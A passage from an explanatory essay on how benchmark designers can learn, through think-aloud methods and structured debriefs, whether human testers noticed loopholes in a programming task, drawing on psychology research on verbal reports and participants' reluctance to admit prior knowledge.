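The researchers should save their questions until a tester has finished all his tasks, because asking about exploits after the first task would lead him to look for them in the rest. Pay is harder to arrange. If attackers earn a bonus for exploits and cooperative testers earn one for honest solutions, the trial compares the combined effects of instructions and pay. A designer choosing between the two ways of testing needs that comparison, but a researcher interested in mindset would want to pay everyone a fixed fee.

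With the invented figures of a 12% and a 59% chance of revealing an exploit, the researchers would need only about 15 attempts per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If attacking raised the chance only from 20% to 30%, they would need about 290 attempts per group, or nearly 200 hours of work per group on tasks as short as the sales task. Several attempts by the same person give less information than the same number by different people, so the real totals would be higher.

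The results would help a designer decide how to spend her testing budget. If cooperative testers open the build folder nearly as often as attackers do but don't mention it, she can keep them and ask better questions. If they never open it, better questions won't help, and she needs someone whose job is to look for exploits.

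## Think-aloud and structured debriefs

A tester who sees the March totals and repairs the program anyway leaves an ordinary record, with a score of 1 and a time of forty minutes. The designer can find out what he noticed only if he tells her. He can talk while he works, comment on a recording afterwards, or answer a fixed set of questions.

### How each method works

In concurrent think-aloud, the designer asks the programmer to say whatever he is thinking as he works. She lets him practise on an unrelated puzzle, then records his voice and screen and says nothing except "keep talking" if he goes quiet. She doesn't ask him to describe or explain what he is doing, which Fox and Charness (2010) note is a different kind of request. She learns of a loophole if he mutters that there is a file of totals here but he'd better not use it.

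In retrospective think-aloud, the tester works in silence while software records the screen. Straight afterwards, a researcher plays the recording and the tester says what he was thinking at each point. For a programming task, the researcher could also keep a timed list of the tester's commands and jump to the moment when he listed the build folder. *The validity of the stimulated retrospective think-aloud method* (Guan, Lee et al., 2006) compared people's retrospective comments with their eye movements and found that the comments gave a valid account of what they had attended to.

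In a structured debrief, every tester answers the same questions in the same order after finishing the task. It takes a few minutes and needs no recording, but it relies more on memory.

Studies disagree about whether people reveal more during a task or after it. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) reports that people making decisions said more, and gave more insight into the steps they took, when they talked while deciding. *Gaze Path Stimulation in Retrospective Think-Aloud*, by Hyrskykari, Ovaska and colleagues, reports that people revealed more when they commented afterwards on a replay showing where they had looked. The replay may explain the difference, since it reminds people of things they would otherwise forget.

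### Which reports to believe

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can reliably report what is in their short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to. Some of it is still available just after a short task, and a good reminder can bring back more. When people are questioned much later, or about something they never attended to, they tend to fill the gap with a plausible guess.

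The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If the designer asks, "Did you see the file of March totals?", a tester can say yes without remembering it. His answer is stronger evidence if she asks whether he saw any files he didn't need and he names the totals himself. The evidence is strongest when a tester mentions the file unprompted while describing his work.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, doubt that people know why they do things. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was almost four times as popular as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

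They also describe an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. People typically then thought of tying a weight to a cord to make it a pendulum, but fewer than a third said the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning.

Ericsson and Simon reply that many such studies asked people about causes they had never attended to, or asked too long afterwards. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were attending to and what they intended, so despite the dispute, the designer can put some trust in a programmer who says he saw the totals and decided not to use them. She should be more cautious about his explanation of why he decided that.

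A tester's omissions are harder to interpret. Ericsson and Simon quote Duncker, who devised the candle problem, as saying that a record of someone's thoughts is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". People tend to stop talking when a task becomes demanding, so a programmer may fall silent after hours of failure, just when he would be most tempted by the file. People also say little about steps that have become automatic with practice, which for a programmer may include listing a folder.

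### Does thinking aloud change the result?

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Plain thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently. A designer who keeps asking "Why are you doing that?" may therefore make her task look easier than it is.

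Some results differ from the average. Fox and Charness found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns. In another experiment, it changed people's accuracy on two of four tasks, one of which was simple addition. Some studies have also found that it hinders people on puzzles solved by sudden insight. Testers may sometimes notice exploits through the same kind of insight, in which case thinking aloud could make them slightly less likely to notice one.

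The effect on time is more consistent. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports that people took about 20% longer when they thought aloud, with longer times in nine of ten studies. At that rate, the forty-minute repair would take 48 minutes. MeasuringU also found that thinking aloud tended to double the dropout rate. Thinking aloud therefore suits pilot testers better than baseliners whose times the designer wants to use.

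Educational testers use think-aloud to check whether pupils answer a question using the skill it is meant to test. On a reading test, for example, a pupil might choose the right option without understanding the passage. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) describes a similar check with 201 people who took the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test. The test's questions suggest a wrong answer that people are supposed to avoid by stopping to think. A typical riddle says that Mary's father has five daughters, four of whom are called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and asks for the name of the fifth (Mary). Participants' spoken thoughts showed that most but not all correct answers involved reflection, a difference that could not be seen from the scores alone.

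### The pact of ignorance

A tester may remember an exploit and still not mention it. Orne pointed out that people in experiments know they aren't supposed to understand too much, because it could make their results useless. The experimenter doesn't want to lose the results either, so neither side tries very hard to discover that the session was spoiled. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". In an example he imagined, the experimenter's accomplices have posed as ordinary participants, and the experimenter asks the real participant afterwards, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The participant says no, and both are relieved.

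The designer of the sales task might ask the programmer, "No problems with the files, then?" Both benefit if he says no, because she can keep the baseline she paid for and he can keep his bonus.

Psychologists have measured this reluctance by having an accomplice tell participants something they shouldn't know, then checking how many admit it. In a 1998 study by Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini, only 1 of 81 participants admitted that an accomplice had given them the answer to the task. In Levy's 1967 study, 1 of 16 admitted to having had information about the study. In Newberry's 1973 experiments, between 30% and 80% of participants lied about having had such information.

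A later experiment tried harder to get honest answers. An accomplice told 69 students that the personality profile they were about to receive would be fake. Afterwards, the students had to spend at least five minutes answering questions alone at a computer, and they read a statement stressing how much the research depended on their honesty. Only 36 of the 69 clearly showed they knew about the deception, and students were even less willing to admit that someone had told them.

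The same researchers asked 456 students what would influence whether they told an experimenter about such suspicions or knowledge. The most common worries were about ruining the study (44%), losing credit or payment (39%) and getting someone else into trouble (35%). Some said they would assume that anything odd was part of the experiment, and a programmer could easily make the same assumption about a file of correct answers.

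These results give two possible values for t, the chance in the earlier formula that a tester who has noticed an exploit tells the designer. With the other invented numbers unchanged, if t is 0, ten testers still have about a 4% chance of revealing the exploit by using it. The chance of revealing it rises to about 6% if t is 1 in 81, and to about 67% if t is 36 in 69. Testers who used the totals are in much the same position as the students were, but those who left the totals alone may be more forthcoming because they have nothing to confess.

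The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* reports that nobody has systematically validated the questions researchers use to find out what participants suspected. Of 1,130 studies published between 2000 and 2022, 75% used some form of deception, but only 12% mentioned asking such questions. The psychologist David Chester thinks researchers should stop excluding participants based on their answers until the questions have been validated, though he thinks the questions can still be used in pilot studies. A benchmark designer has an advantage over a psychologist because she can check a reported loophole by trying it.

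### From open questions to specific ones

Funnel questioning starts with broad questions and gradually narrows. Orne recommended first asking participants what they thought the experiment was about, and asking specific questions only much later. In a survey of 77 social psychologists who used deception, 55% described using a funnel.

The order of the questions matters because once the designer has asked about something specific, such as the build folder, she can't find out whether the tester would have brought it up himself. But if she asks only broad questions, she will miss things he could have told her.

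In memory experiments, for example, people who have learned to link word A with B, and B with C, are then quicker to learn to link A with C. In 1952, Bugelski and Scharlock questioned people informally after such an experiment and found nobody who had noticed using the B words. Dean and Martin (1966) showed people the items again and asked what came to mind, and a majority reported using at least one of the linking words. Ericsson and Simon think the better questioning is the most obvious reason for the difference. Nisbett and Wilson mention another explanation for results like these, that detailed questions can suggest a connection people hadn't made before.

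Sources also differ on what to do when someone says "I don't know". Orne would encourage them to guess, because most people turn out to have definite ideas. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could correctly predict from a set of patterns whether he would win a game, but said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description.

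A wrong guess does the designer little harm, because she can test it. If a tester guesses that the build folder contains answers, the designer can open the folder and look. But she should record it as a guess, or she will overestimate how many testers noticed the answers while working.

### A proposed debrief for the sales task

The following protocol is a proposal built from these methods, not an established procedure for benchmarks.

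Before the programmer starts, the designer tells him that she will record his screen and that a colleague will ask him about the task afterwards. She doesn't mention loopholes. When he finishes, she confirms his fee and any bonus in writing, so that he has no reason to protect them. The colleague then reads out a short statement:

"We have already settled your payment, and your answers won't affect it or whether we hire you again. Most new tasks have faults, and we would like to hear about any you saw."

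The statement includes no promise that his answers won't affect how the designer uses his results, because if he copied the totals, she will need to leave his time out of the baseline. The colleague then asks eight questions.

| | Question | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What do you think this task was meant to test? | Shows which shortcuts he would regard as cheating |
| 2 | Can you take me through what you did, from the beginning? | Gives him a chance to mention an exploit without a prompt |
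| 3 | Did anything seem odd or out of place? | Picks up things he noticed but thought unimportant |
| 4 | (While watching the recording) What were you looking at here, and what did you think it was? | Reminds him of files he opened briefly |
| 5 | Did you think of any other way to get the score, even one you rejected or couldn't get to work? | Finds exploits he declined or failed to carry out |
| 6 | Did you use any of those ways, even partly? | Finds exploits that the record doesn't make obvious |
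| 7 | Did another person or an AI tool tell you about a way to get the score? | Shows whether testers are passing exploits on |
| 8 | If you had to score 1 without repairing the program, what would you try? | Produces new ideas |

Orne preferred an interviewer who hadn't seen how the participant behaved. The colleague should therefore ask the first three questions without knowing the score or having watched the recording. The person who wrote the task shouldn't be the interviewer, because they would probably be hoping to hear that it has no faults.

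The programmer could answer most questions aloud and type his answers to questions 6 and 7 in private. In one experiment, people were slightly more open about their suspicions on a computer than in an interview. But Ericsson and Simon cite evidence that writing ideas down makes people censor them more than saying them aloud. Using both methods is a compromise, and a designer with many testers could compare the two methods.

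Just before question 5, the colleague offers a bounty, perhaps $50 for each loophole that the programmer names and the designer can confirm. Waiting until then keeps the money from influencing his answers to the broader questions. The bounty should cover both exploits he used and exploits he heard about from others. In the experiment with the fake profiles, students who could earn extra course credit for correctly stating the study's purpose revealed more of what they knew about it, but were less likely to admit that someone had told them, possibly because they feared losing the reward.

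The bounty should also go to every tester who names the loophole, not just the first. Otherwise a tester who suspects that others have already reported it has less reason to speak up, and the designer can't count how many people noticed it. But testers could then earn money by sharing answers, and question 7 may not detect this.

Suppose the programmer doesn't mention the totals in his first three answers. On the recording, he opens the file after 12 minutes and closes it a few seconds later. When the colleague asks about this, the programmer says he realised the totals were the right answers and thought using them would be cheating. The colleague logs his exact words, the question that prompted them and the time on the recording.

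Someone else then checks the claim by writing a program that prints the totals and running the grader on it. The program scores 1, so the designer pays the bounty and fixes the task. She records the exploit as one that the tester noticed and declined. If the file had never appeared on his screen and he had not suggested looking for leftover answers until question 8, he would still have earned the bounty, but she wouldn't have counted him as noticing the exploit during the task.

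### Protecting a timed baseline

A baseliner who expects questions about loopholes may spend part of the attempt looking for them, and their completion time would then no longer measure how long an ordinary programmer needs. The simplest solution is to raise the subject only after the timed attempt ends, when it can no longer affect the result.

This works well if he does only one task. If he does five, a full debrief after the first could change how he approaches the others, a risk that Ericsson and Simon also point out. The designer could ask questions 1 to 3 after each task, since they aren't about other ways to get the score, and save the rest for the end. By then he will have forgotten some of what he saw, so she will depend more on the recordings.

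She could also choose a few baseliners at random to answer all eight questions after their first task, and give them no more timed work. Their memories would be fresh, and the questions would not affect the other baseliners' times. If baseliners are expensive, though, the better answers may not be worth losing the remaining attempts.

### Exploits that no tester noticed

The methods differ in what they can recover, as the table shows for the March totals.

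| What the tester did | Thinking aloud | Commenting on a recording | Debrief without a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the totals as a way to score and declined | Recovers it if he says so | Likely to recover it if he is candid | Recovers it if he remembers and is candid |
| Tried to edit the checking script and failed | Likely to recover it | Recovers it, because the attempt is on screen | Recovers it if he is candid |
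| Saw the totals but not how to use them | May recover it if he mentions the file | Recovers it if the designer recognises the file | Recovers it only if he remembers the file |
| Never opened the build folder | Doesn't recover it | Doesn't recover it | Recovers it only if he thinks of it when asked |

In the third case, the tester doesn't have to understand what he saw. He may say he assumed the file was left over from building the container, and the designer, who knows what the file contains, can see the loophole at once. A plain debrief could easily miss it, because a tester who thought the file was useless wouldn't think of it when asked about other ways to get the score.

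If he never opened the folder, only question 8 is likely to help. But the repair he has just finished may keep him from thinking of anything else, as the familiar checkmate did for the chess players. Someone new to the task would probably answer that question better, especially if they could search the container while answering.
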